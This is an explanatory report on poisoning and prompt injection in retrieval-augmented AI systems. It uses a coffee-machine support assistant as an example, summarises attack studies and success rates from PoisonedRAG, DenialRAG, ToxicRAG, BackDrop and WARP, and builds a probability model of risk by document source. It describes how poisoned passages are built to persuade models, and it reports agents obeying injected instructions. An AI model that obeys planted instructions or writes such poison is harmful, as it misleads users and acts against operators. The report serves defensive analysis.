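# Document sources in retrieval-augmented systems: who controls their content and how much injection risk each brings

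## What a poisoned document is and what it can do

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents that the system fetches for each question. Without these documents, the model relies only on its training, which doesn't include last week's price list or a company's leave policy, and it sometimes makes up answers. Fetching documents eases both problems and lets the operator correct the system by editing a file instead of retraining the model. AI search engines, customer-support assistants and workplace assistants all use RAG.

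A system's corpus is all the documents it can retrieve, whether from its own index or the live web. Staff write some of that text, and the rest may come from users, customers, business partners, outside data services and strangers on the web. Anyone who can add or change text that the system may later retrieve has write access and can influence its answers. A poisoned document is one that an attacker writes or alters to change what the system says or does.

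### From index to answer

Take a company that sells coffee machines and runs a support assistant. A customer asks how often to descale one model, and the manufacturer's manual gives the interval as three months.

The system prepares its documents long before a user asks a question. It splits each one into passages, or chunks, because a whole manual would take up too much of the prompt and match no single question well. For one test in *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) split a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The vector for the passage on descaling is close to those for other passages about limescale and far from those for the warranty terms.

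When the question arrives, the system embeds it as well and looks for the nearest passages. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the procedure in two lines:

R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the corpus, E the embedding model and σ a similarity measure such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. R(q, D) is the set of k passages with the highest scores; experiments often set k to 5. F is the language model, P the operator's instructions and y the answer. Between retrieval and generation, many production systems add a reranker, a model that reads each candidate passage together with the question and reorders the list.

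In the example, the descaling passage scores highest and goes into the prompt with four others, and the model tells the customer to descale every three months. Neither line of the procedure accounts for who wrote a passage or whether it is true. The system selects passages by their resemblance to the question. Exposure occurs when an attacker's passage resembles the question closely enough that the system retrieves it and shows it to the model.

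### One stream for instructions and evidence

In the second line, F takes three separate inputs, but the system joins the operator's instructions, the retrieved passages and the customer's question into one sequence of text. The model then continues that sequence token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers can put labels around the passages, and training can make a model favour the operator's instructions. Both change how likely the model is to follow a sentence in a passage, but neither makes it impossible.

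Security engineers tend to compare this with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a website pastes a visitor's entry straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL into the form and the database will run it. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry separately so that the database never interprets the entry as a command.

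The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that language models have no counterpart to the parameterised query, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". He concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection in the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that somebody with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but on his account this one can't, so the designer should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit what the system can do when it does.

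David C hedges the forecast ("may", "a good chance"), and he thinks marking off outside text, though only a partial measure, makes attacks harder. His firmest advice concerns tools. If the model can send email or call other software, he says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He also repeats a rule, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading a party's text should have its privileges reduced to that party's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise attributes the problem to the lack of separation between trusted internal instructions and untrusted external data. The NCSC later co-wrote *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The paper advises organisations never to give AI agents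 broad or unrestricted access.

### False claims and planted instructions

In false-claim poisoning, an attacker plants false information in the corpus without addressing the model or giving it commands. For example, they might get a page into the coffee company's corpus saying that the manufacturer has extended the descaling interval to twelve months. The system retrieves the page because it is about descaling, and the model treats it as evidence and tells the customer to descale every twelve months.

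Now suppose the page gives the correct interval but also asks any AI assistant that reads it to end its reply with a fact about penguins. If the assistant tells the customer "every three months" and then adds a remark on emperor penguins, it has followed a stranger's instruction as if it came from the operator or the user, which is called indirect prompt injection. David C gives a more serious example, in which a job applicant hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate.

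The research literature makes the same distinction. Tran and colleagues separate "misleading evidence" from an "instruction-bearing payload". *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a filter for retrieved passages, excludes prompt injection because the payloads it studies carry "a false fact, not an instruction". A filter has some chance of detecting a sentence that addresses an AI assistant in a coffee-machine manual, because it is out of place there, but a wrong number in a well-written paragraph looks like any other number. A model that perfectly resisted planted instructions would still repeat the twelve-month interval.

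Injected instructions and false claims also differ in the damage they can do, though the difference is not clear-cut. An injected instruction can target anything the system can do, including using its tools. A false claim works through whoever believes it, which in a plain question-answering system means the reader. If the system acts on its own answers, a false claim can also cause a harmful action directly. For example, an assistant that pays invoices can send money to the wrong place, without any injected instruction, if a document gives it the wrong account number. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by what they damage. Integrity attacks produce content or actions of the attacker's choosing, availability attacks make the system refuse legitimate questions, and confidentiality attacks extract protected text. The survey adds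 that any of the three can escalate from a bad answer to an unsafe action.

### Trust for facts and authority to instruct

An operator who asks whether a source is trustworthy is usually asking both whether to believe what it states and whether to let it direct the system's behaviour. A coffee machine's manual deserves a good deal of trust on facts such as the descaling interval, because the manufacturer knows the machine best, but it should have no authority over what the system does.

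Grammar alone cannot distinguish the two, because manuals are full of imperatives. If the manual reads "order a new filter before you begin", the assistant should pass that advice on to the customer, who can then decide. If an assistant with access to the shop's ordering system simply placed the order, it would be treating a sentence written for a human reader as a command to itself. Authority to instruct the assistant belongs to the operator, who writes the system's instructions, and to the user, within the operator's limits. A document does not have that authority, even if it is accurate or comes from a respected firm.

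An operator loses little by denying documents the authority to instruct the assistant, because hardly any reference document has a legitimate need for it. The operator does have to trust some of their factual claims, since otherwise there is no reason to retrieve them, and false-claim poisoning exploits that trust. A single grade per source, from untrusted to trusted, therefore works badly, because the manual would rank near the top for factual trust and at the bottom for authority. The operator can write both judgements into a policy, but the model receives the policy and the documents as a single stream of text, so it will follow the policy only most of the time.

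### PoisonedRAG: five passages per question

Most later work on false-claim poisoning starts from a 2024 experiment by Zou and colleagues. Their attacker picks a question and a wrong answer and can add a few passages to the corpus, but cannot see the corpus or query the model. Each passage must rank among the top k for the question and lead a model that reads it to give the wrong answer. These conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question matches it almost perfectly but contains no answer.

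Each poisoned passage had two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to steer the answer. GPT-4 wrote the steering part, about thirty words from which a model would conclude the wrong answer, in around two attempts per passage. For the retrieval part, an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever puts the question in front of the steering text. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can optimise the wording of the retrieval part, but this helped little.

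With five such passages per question and five passages retrieved (k = 5), the poison could fill the whole context. Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three public benchmarks, Natural Questions (2.7 million clean passages from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5.2 million, also from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million from the web). The simple version of the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively, with PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, and on 97%, 93% and 92% with GPT-4. The corpus of 21 million Wikipedia pieces offered no more protection, with success rates between 94% and 100%. The attack succeeded less often, 52% to 72% of the time, against an agent that searched in several steps.

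Their comparisons show that both parts of the passage matter. A passage containing only the question was retrieved every time on Natural Questions but changed just 3% of answers. The steering part alone changed 69% of answers on Natural Questions and 57% on MS-MARCO, because the retriever often missed it. It changed 100% on HotpotQA, where the steering text was already similar enough to the question to be retrieved. A planted instruction to give the wrong answer, with the question included to help retrieval, changed 62%, 93% and 71% of answers on the three datasets. On the models of that time, planting false information worked better than planting instructions.

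The models are now outdated, and the test favored the attacker because the context held only poisoned passages. Zou and colleagues found that success fell once k exceeded the number of poisoned passages, because correct text then entered the context. Munir and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-3.5 with five poisoned passages among fifty retrieved, and still measured success rates of 67%, 87% and 64%. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because their retriever was weak on clean text. On Natural Questions, it brought only 18% of the relevant clean passages into the top five.

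### The single-document attacks of 2026

Many attackers could not place five coordinated passages. Research in 2026 has moved to a harder setting, where the attacker can place only one document per question and correct passages can fill the rest of the context.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) limited the attacker to a single passage of at most 100 words. Earlier attacks mostly avoided mentioning the correct answer, in case that led the model to give it. A DenialRAG passage states the correct answer, calls it a common error, offers a reason why older sources got it wrong, and ends with a reference to some official record. The researchers tested the attack on 100 questions from each of the same three benchmarks, with k set to 5, and kept only questions that the unpoisoned system answered correctly. They used eight models: four cheaper ones (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and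 GPT-5-mini) and four that the paper classes as frontier models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash). They also ran four older attacks under the same one-document limit.

| Attack, one document per question | How the passage argues | Mean success, cheaper models | Mean success, frontier models | GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions / HotpotQA / MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | States the wrong answer | 54.7% | 42.8% | 46 / 46 / 30% |
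| AuthChain | Cites invented experts and institutions | 73.9% | 49.3% | 38 / 47 / 29% |
| PIA-direct | Direct, instruction-style injection | 77.8% | 57.8% | 54 / 57 / 53% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | Presents the correct answer as out of date | 76.5% | 64.7% | 76 / 91 / 69% |
| DenialRAG | Names the correct answer and denies it | 83.5% | 53.2% | 44 / 44 / 31% |

Stronger models resist every attack better on average, but none resists them all. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, rejected most of the flat denials but accepted the claim that the facts had recently changed in 69% to 91% of cases. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model can check a contradiction against what it remembers but cannot rule out a change that happened after training. This weakness is hard to train away because operators build RAG systems so that new documents will override old knowledge.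 Resistance also does not rise steadily from one version to the next. The instruction-style attack reached 92%, 99% and 91% on GPT-5.2, compared with 41%, 59% and 36% on the older GPT-4o.

Adding clean passages did not weaken the attack in the researchers' tests on two small models. With the poisoned passage fixed in the context, DenialRAG succeeded on 83% to 93% of Natural Questions items however many clean passages surrounded it, up to nineteen. All these figures call for caution because the researchers counted a success whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which would include replies that mention it only to reject it.

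*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one document with a longer false account. The document says that the familiar answer used to be right, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists authorities who supposedly now agree on the new one. Across four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters), the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions items, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA items and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO items.

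These rates need more caution than DenialRAG's, mostly for reasons that Lu and colleagues give. They searched only part of each benchmark. The Natural Questions index held between 115 and 127 clean passages, HotpotQA's held 200 and MS-MARCO's held 9,139. They added 100 poisoned documents to each index, one per question. Poisoned documents therefore made up nearly half of the Natural Questions index, a third of HotpotQA's and about 1% of MS-MARCO's. Success fell in that order, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Each figure also comes from a single run. In a separate test of retrievers, with what the paper describes as the same model, retriever and default settings, the Natural Questions rate for LLaMA-3-8B was 71%, compared with 88% in the main run. One document of this type seems to work often on small models, but the rate is uncertain.

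The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of attack. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which uses pairs of documents that work only when the system retrieves both, reports success rates from 46.7% on GPT-5.3 (7 of 15 scenarios) to 93.3% on Llama 4 (14 of 15).

### What these experiments assume

In all the main experiments above, the attacker inserts text but doesn't change what is already there. In Lu and colleagues' setup, for example, the attacker can append one document per question and cannot delete or modify existing ones. The correct passages stay in the corpus and compete with the inserted text, so these experiments understate the danger from anyone who can edit. If an employee changes "three months" to "twelve months" in the manual itself, the false passage doesn't have to outrank the correct one, because the correct one no longer exists. Zou and colleagues consider malicious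 Wikipedia edits as a route for their attack, but their experiments only add text. *The Silent Saboteur*, an attack listed by Xu and colleagues, does use editing and alters documents that are already relevant to the question.

Other assumptions favour the attacker. Zou, Zhurekbay and Lu and their colleagues all assume that the attacker knows the question in advance, almost word for word. That is realistic for "how often should I descale this machine" but much less so for the long, specific questions people ask a workplace assistant. The technique does not always depend on this knowledge, since 31 of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed describe attacks that target future questions the attacker has not seen, or try to extract records the attacker cannot name beforehand.

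The experiments also tend to give the retriever the poisoned document whole. According to *Confundo* (2026), real systems do not index documents verbatim, and the practical effect of earlier attacks is "far more limited" than their published rates suggest. Splitting a document can separate the part that gets it retrieved from the part that contains the false claim. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that the experiments omit a reranker. Neither paper offers operators much reassurance, because each presents a new attack designed to survive realistic processing. A passage of a hundred words or fewer, like DenialRAG's, may also fit inside one chunk and avoid being split.

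The largest assumption is that the attacker has write access. Lu and colleagues state that whether a particular deployment grants it is "outside the scope of the evaluation", and the other experiments in effect also leave this question out, because they begin with the poison already in the corpus. A 90% success rate therefore applies only to attackers who have already managed to plant a document. Planting one may take a minute and a free account on a public wiki, but it may take a stolen password if the target is a manual that only two employees can edit.

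## From control over content to injection risk

How hard it is to plant a document in a source depends on who can write to that source. An operator who looks only at where a document came from can easily misjudge that difficulty.

### Author, storing party and delivering party

Every document has an author, a party that stores it, and a party that delivers it to the RAG system. One organisation may fill all three roles. If the coffee machine's manufacturer writes the manual, hosts it and sends it to the company's assistant on request, trusting the manual means trusting only the manufacturer.

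Now suppose the coffee company lets customers post reviews under each machine in its online shop. A stranger writes that the manufacturer has changed its advice and that descaling once a year is enough. The company stores this review on its own server, and its own search index delivers it to the support assistant. The review has the same web domain as the company's official care instructions. The company's good name is a reason to believe those instructions, because the company wrote them, but it is almost no evidence that a stranger's review is accurate.

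The company's reputation may indicate how it moderates reviews, but a moderator who removes insults and advertising has no particular reason to check a descaling interval. A "verified purchase" badge confirms that the reviewer bought a machine but not that the review is true. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) names product reviews and support tickets as legitimate channels through which an attacker can reach a knowledge base, and adds that a planted instruction can be invisible to human reviewers but still read by the model. According to the same paper, models also tend to trust retrieved text implicitly because it arrives through the system's own retrieval path.

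The delivering party is the easiest of the three to verify. The operator can use a secure connection or an API key (a password that one program sends to another) to confirm which company sent the text, but someone else may have written it. The storing party can edit a review, and the delivering party may shorten, translate or summarise it, so anyone who breaks into either company can also change what the reader sees. For a feed of machine specifications, a technician at the manufacturer might write the text, a distributor store it and a data company deliver it. The coffee company then depends on the security of three firms and may have a contract with only one of them.

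### Who controls the six kinds of source

The table below shows common arrangements for six kinds of source. The rows are not ranked by risk, and individual operators' arrangements will differ in places.

| Source | Who can write | Does the operator know the writer? | Review before admission | Can the text change after approval? | Whose sessions read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documentation | Employees, contractors and software that copies text in | Usually, through a work account; often not for text copied from outside | Anything from formal sign-off to none, as on many wikis | Yes, anyone with editing rights can change it | Those of all staff with access, and of customers if a public assistant uses it |
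| User uploads | Whoever wrote the file, and the user who uploads it | The uploader, yes; the file's author, often not | Usually a check of file type and a malware scan | The stored copy rarely changes; a linked file can | Usually the uploader's own; a whole team's in a shared workspace |
| Web search results | Anyone who can publish a page or post on someone else's | Rarely | None by the operator; the search engine applies its own ranking and spam rules | Yes, at any time and without notice | Those of any user whose question brings up the page |
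| Third-party APIs | The provider, its suppliers and sometimes its users | The provider, yes; the author, often not | The operator vets the provider, seldom each response | Yes, every call can return new text | Those of any user whose question triggers the call |
| Partner feeds | The partner's staff and systems, and its own suppliers | The partner firm, yes; the individual, rarely | A contract and format checks, sometimes a sample of entries | Yes, with every update | Those of all users who ask about what the feed covers |
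| Customer submissions | Anyone who can reach the form | Sometimes, by an account or email address that may be false | A spam filter, sometimes a moderator or support agent | Often, through edits and follow-up messages | Those of support staff, and of other customers if the operator indexes submissions |

With APIs and feeds, the operator usually approves a company once and then accepts whatever text it sends. With uploads, the operator knows who provided the file, but that person may not have written it, as when a recruiter uploads a candidate's CV. The audience column matters because an instruction hidden in that CV may reach only the recruiter's session, while the same instruction on a wiki page could reach every employee who asks about the page's subject.

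Security researchers have used coarser grades. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) catalogues 38 attacks and 41 risks drawn from 43 publications. An engineer describes a system by six properties, and a set of rules marks which risks apply. One property is control over incoming documents, which can be internal, authenticated or open, with "open" covering both the public internet and untrusted suppliers. This property matters because 16 of the 38 attacks enter with documents. The rules lower four poisoning risks when ingestion is internal but none when it is authenticated or open, so requiring a login does not by itself lower the risks.

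That treatment of logins seems reasonable, because an account shows who wrote something but not whether they are honest. The internal grade is harder to defend, because it covers both a manual that two people can edit and a wiki that the whole company can edit. It would also cover a customer's review pasted into that wiki. The rules classify a risk as lower but don't include an estimate of how much lower. A single researcher did the underlying coding, and Nouyep and colleagues have yet to validate the scheme on production systems.

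### Risk as a product of probabilities

To compare sources by risk, an operator has to combine who can write with what happens to the text afterwards. A poisoned document does damage only if a hostile author writes it, the operator admits it to the corpus, the system retrieves it for somebody's question, and the model adopts its claim or obeys its instruction. Write W, A, R and M for these four events and H for the average harm when all of them occur:

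Risk = P(W) × P(A | W) × P(R | A) × P(M | R) × H

The bar means "given that", so P(A | W) is the probability that the operator admits the text given that a hostile author has written it. Each event can happen only if the one before it has, so it is enough to condition each probability on the previous event.

Consider the coffee company's public ticket form, whose old tickets its assistant can search, and its internal wiki. The following numbers are invented, and they treat each source as receiving at most one poisoned text in a year:

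Ticket form: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0036

Internal wiki: 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.004

Anyone can submit a ticket, so a hostile author is likely to do so (0.8), and nine in ten poisoned tickets pass the spam filter (0.9). A poisoned ticket is seldom retrieved, because many others resemble it (0.1), and the model seldom relies on what it says, because the operator has instructed it to treat tickets as unverified complaints (0.05). Few employees would sabotage the wiki (0.02), but nobody reviews their edits, so a poisoned edit would always get through (1). It would be retrieved about half the time, because the wiki has few pages on each subject (0.5), and the model would rely on it more often than on a ticket, because the operator's instructions describe the wiki as the company's reference (0.4).

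If a successful injection does equal harm through either source, the wiki carries slightly more risk than the ticket form, although a hostile author is 40 times less likely there. A hostile author's text succeeds with probability 0.2 in the wiki and 0.0045 in a ticket, a ratio of 44, which slightly outweighs the rarity of hostile employees. An operator who ranked these sources only by who can write to them would put all the effort into the ticket form.

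The order of the two results isn't reliable. The two products would be equal if the chance of a hostile employee were 0.018 instead of 0.02, and no company can estimate that chance so precisely. The calculation is more useful for finding an easy improvement. A second person who checked wiki edits and caught half the bad ones would halve the wiki's risk, whatever the other numbers are.

Harm can differ more between sources than the probabilities do. If the staff assistant that reads the wiki can issue refunds and the customer assistant that reads the tickets can only reply with text, H is larger for the wiki, and the difference between 0.004 and 0.0036 is too small to matter.

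### How much of the question the attacker must know

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the retrieval factor on its own. The researchers planted texts in two public research collections, SciFact (5,183 documents, 300 test queries) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents, 323 queries), and recorded what the retriever returned, without asking any model for an answer. Each planted text contained some or all of the words of one query, usually followed by an injection text from a public benchmark. The researchers counted an exposure when at least one text written for a query reached its top ten results. Most of the figures below come from a hybrid retriever that merges a keyword ranking (BM25) with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older statistical method for matching texts by topic.

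The attacker needed to know only part of the question. On the 162 SciFact queries with at least eight significant words, five texts built around two randomly chosen significant words (19.9% of the total on average) produced exposure for 39.5% of queries. Using four words (39.7%) raised exposure to 89.5%. On NFCorpus, two words produced exposure for 84.8% of queries, but those queries contain only about two and a half significant words on average, so two words were often the whole query. Sung and colleagues therefore treat the long SciFact queries as the cleaner test of partial knowledge.

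They varied the number of poisoned texts for an attacker who knew the full query. The results below are again for the hybrid retriever.

| Poisoned texts per query | SciFact: exposure | SciFact: queries with a relevant document in the top ten | NFCorpus: exposure | NFCorpus: queries with a relevant document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.3% | 0% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 64.7% | 88.9% | 60.7% |
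| 3 | 100% | 59.3% | 90.7% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 54.7% | 91.0% | 55.1% |

One poisoned text was enough for exposure on every SciFact query and nearly nine in ten NFCorpus queries. Further texts mostly pushed good documents down or out of the results. SciFact's nDCG, a standard 0-to-1 score for ranking quality, fell from 0.465 without poison to 0.328 with one text and 0.183 with five. Five texts are about 0.1% of either collection, so a low overall share of poisoned documents doesn't mean the risk is low if the attacker has aimed them at particular questions. The partial-knowledge results all used five texts per query, so neither experiment shows how often a single text built on two guessed words would reach the results.

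When every query had its own five poisoned texts in the same corpus, the retriever also returned poisoned texts for queries they weren't written for. On NFCorpus, the LSA retriever returned a text aimed at the query for 80.5% of queries, but it returned at least one poisoned text for 96.6%, and on average seven of the top ten results were poisoned. This was an extreme case, because poisoned texts made up 31% of the corpus.

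BGE-small, a modern and compact neural embedding model, did no better. Five texts containing only the query reached the top ten every time on both collections. Adding the injection text left exposure at 100% on SciFact and lowered it to 98.8% on NFCorpus. An attacker can therefore get a document retrieved by putting the query's words in it, and can add an instruction with almost no loss in ranking.

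Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting documents that repeat too much of the query. Removing texts that contained at least 95% of the query's words, weighted by rarity, eliminated exposure when the poison copied the full query. It also halved ranking quality on clean NFCorpus searches, from 0.267 to 0.134, because good documents repeat the query too. When attackers used only four words, the same rule still allowed exposure for 78.0% of SciFact queries and 22.3% of NFCorpus queries. Lowering the threshold to 40% stopped most of these texts but left clean searches almost useless, with scores of 0.082 and 0.065. Reordering results to make them less repetitive did not change exposure.

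*SearchInject* (2026), a paper on a filter for search results, found similar rates without its filter. Across 300 queries and four families of poisoned text, the poisoned text reached the top ten in 84.5% to 94.1% of cases, depending on the retriever. The filter reduced this to between 13.8% and 15.8% and wrongly removed about 0.6% of clean material. This is a much better tradeoff than the word-overlap rule's, but it applies to known families of poisoned text, and attackers can write other kinds.

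These experiments suggest that the ticket form's retrieval factor of 0.1 in the worked example is much too low for an attacker who can guess the question. A factor of 0.9 raises the form's product to 0.0324, about eight times the wiki's. However, the experiments used small collections, and a poisoned ticket would face more competition in a company with hundreds of thousands of tickets about the same few faults. Competition alone is not a dependable defence, since PoisonedRAG's passages succeeded in corpora of several million texts. A stranger can easily guess that customers will ask about descaling, but an employee is much better placed to guess what colleagues will ask about supplier contracts.

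### Reading a planted text and acting on it

The last probability in the product, that the model adopts or obeys what it reads, is easy to misjudge from published success rates, because an agent that ignores a planted instruction may have resisted it or may never have opened the document. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, recorded the two cases separately. Their benchmark, BackDrop, gives an AI agent an ordinary task, such as changing the user's payment password, in a simulated set of nine apps and plants hazards in its surroundings. One is a conventional injection, an instruction in a record telling whoever reads it to do something unrelated to the task. Another is a message in which someone other than the user requests a change that only the user should authorise, such as a contact proposing a different password.

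With all the hazards in place, agents saw the injected text in 56.0% of runs and obeyed it in 19.5% of those, averaged over 16 models. They saw the message from another person in 77.4% of runs and followed it in 46.2% of those. Counting all runs, including those where agents never saw the injected text, would have lowered the obedience rate for injection from 19.5% to 10.2%.

The worked example used invented numbers that made the model eight times as likely to act on the wiki as on a ticket, but in BackDrop, agents followed a person's message only 2.4 times as often as an injection. With that ratio, the wiki's 0.4 would fall to about 0.12 and its product to 0.0012, a third of the ticket form's 0.0036.

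The comparison is loose because a wiki page differs from a message from a friend, and the two hazards also involved different requests. In 195 scenarios, the researchers had added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails, which led it to the planted material, so the exposure figures don't carry over to ordinary use. A single obedience rate for "the model" would also hide large differences between settings. Agents failed 3.6% of the tasks they could otherwise complete when the injections were in emails, and 24.3% when they were in text messages.

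### Repeated attempts and attackers who choose

The worked example allowed each hostile author one text, but a public form accepts any number of tickets. Given a hostile author, each ticket succeeds with probability 0.0045. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n tickets succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0045)ⁿ, which is 36% for a hundred tickets. Multiplied by the 0.8 chance that such an author exists, this gives the ticket form a figure of about 0.29, up from 0.0036. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one ticket will catch its copies and because a hundred strange tickets may alert somebody. Even so, someone sending tickets can experiment more freely than an insider who edits the wiki under their own name.

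Users' questions also give an attacker repeated attempts, because a document that stays in the corpus gets another chance each time a question retrieves it. If the model follows an injected instruction 5% of the time, 20 exposures give a 64% chance that it does so at least once, again assuming independence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search in several steps, describes each further retrieval step as a new opportunity to meet injected text. An operator therefore has to decide whether the product measures risk per question, per document or per year, and use the same unit for every source.

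A harder problem is that attackers choose where to attack. Terrorism analysts have argued about this for years, because the US Department of Homeland Security used a similar formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that such methods can fail to direct resources where they reduce risk most. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explained that an intelligent adversary makes the factors depend on one another. Protecting one target changes the probability of an attack on another. An analysis that ignores this will overstate a defence's value if attackers can go elsewhere, and understate it if the defence would have deterred them.

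Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the product of conditional probabilities above, which is correct as arithmetic and doesn't treat the four events as independent. But the result can mislead when an operator estimates each number once and then changes one while holding the rest fixed. Suppose the company tightens its ticket filter so that it admits 9% of poisoned tickets instead of 90%. The calculated risk from the form drops by a factor of ten. But if the assistant also reads product reviews and the attacker posts one instead, the company's total risk may hardly change.

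Brown and Cox (2011) work through an example of the same mistake in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing its deaths to 100,000, or partly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker knows only these odds, he should choose B, so the defender should protect only against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, he will switch to A the 40% of the time that it wouldn't. Protecting only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the protection saves 576,000.

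This kind of research is easy and risk-free against a RAG system. An attacker can post a harmless review containing an unusual detail, ask the company's assistant about the machine, and check whether the answer includes the detail. If it does, the attacker knows that the company lets reviews into the system and that the system retrieves them. Brown and Cox also point out that an attacker who waits for good conditions will succeed more often than an average over all days would suggest.

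Analysts had not agreed on a replacement when the National Research Council reported. Some wanted game-theory models, which represent the attacker's choices explicitly, but the council noted that these weren't yet ready for problems of realistic complexity. It also cited JASON, a scientific group that advises the US Defense Department, which had recommended working on smaller, testable parts of the problem, like the one the retrieval experiments address.

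Nobody has done the same for hostile authorship. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) study documents that make a system give vague answers. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, they assume that the attacker can write to part of the corpus through public data feeds or third-party data integration. They call this realistic for systems that rely on web search or collaborative wikis, but don't measure how often it happens. Tran and colleagues call the usual assumption "insert-only" access, which fits a stranger who can submit a ticket better than an employee who can edit documents. Sung and colleagues say their conditions are "not estimates of real-world attack frequency".

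An operator could fill in some of this from its own records, such as by counting the submitted tickets that contain text addressed to an AI assistant. The count would miss false claims, which look like ordinary complaints, and any attempts that nobody recognised. For the wiki, the company would be estimating the chance of an event it may never have seen.

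## Web search results and crawled pages

An assistant with web search retrieves from a corpus that nobody administers. Anyone with a domain name or a free forum account can add text to it without the operator's approval. However, most new text never reaches the assistant. A search engine has to find the page, index it and rank it highly for the assistant's query, which often differs from the user's question. The assistant then either opens the page or uses only the snippet, the short excerpt shown with each search result. It may also truncate long pages before the model reads them. In the product of probabilities above, hostile authorship is likely and admission is nearly automatic, so most of the protection comes from the retrieval factor.

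Some operators instead build their own index by crawling sites they have approved. They rarely choose who writes on those sites, and an approved page can change later.

An attacker who wants a system to retrieve their text can publish a new page and try to make it rank, or add the text to a page that search engines already return.

### Publishing a page and making it rank

Businesses have spent decades trying to raise their pages in search results through search engine optimisation (SEO). *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $80 billion a year for the SEO industry, which suggests how hard it is to secure a good position. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the newer practice of writing content so that AI systems will retrieve, summarise or cite it. Aggarwal and colleagues, who formalised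 GEO in 2024, found that authoritative language, quotations, citations and statistics can affect whether a page appears in a generated answer. GEO includes both a manufacturer adding a clear table of a machine's descaling intervals to its website and a rival publishing an invented safety warning about that machine.

A new page is most likely to influence AI answers when few other pages cover its subject. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a journalist put a made-up claim on a personal page and mainstream AI assistants repeated it as fact within a day. The paper also cites a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network in a third of the responses tested. The network publishes millions of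 little-read articles a year, but later research by Alyukov and colleagues attributed such citations less to the volume of text than to "data voids", niche questions with little authoritative coverage. A false page about one discontinued machine might have almost no competitors, compared with thousands for a page about descaling in general.

### WARP: adding text to a page that already ranks

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, all at Cornell Tech, tested deep-research agents, which split a user's question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. They found that, on many topics, the searches keep returning the same few pages of user-generated content, which anyone can add to. Running many searches therefore may not protect an agent against a single bad page.

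Their attack, WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), has three steps. The attacker searches for questions on a topic and notes which editable pages keep coming up. They write a short passage that promotes something and is general enough to suit any question on that topic. Then they post it, for example as a Reddit comment or a Wikipedia edit. They don't need to know how a user will phrase a question or which searches the agent will run, and they have no control over the search engine.

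The value of a page to the attacker depends on its recurrence, which is a simple fraction:

ρ(u) = (questions for which the agent retrieves page u) / (all questions on the topic)

A page that an agent retrieves for 8 of 11 questions has a recurrence of 0.73. Recurrence measures only how often the agent retrieves the page. The agent may still rank the page too low to use it, cut off the relevant part, or ignore its content.

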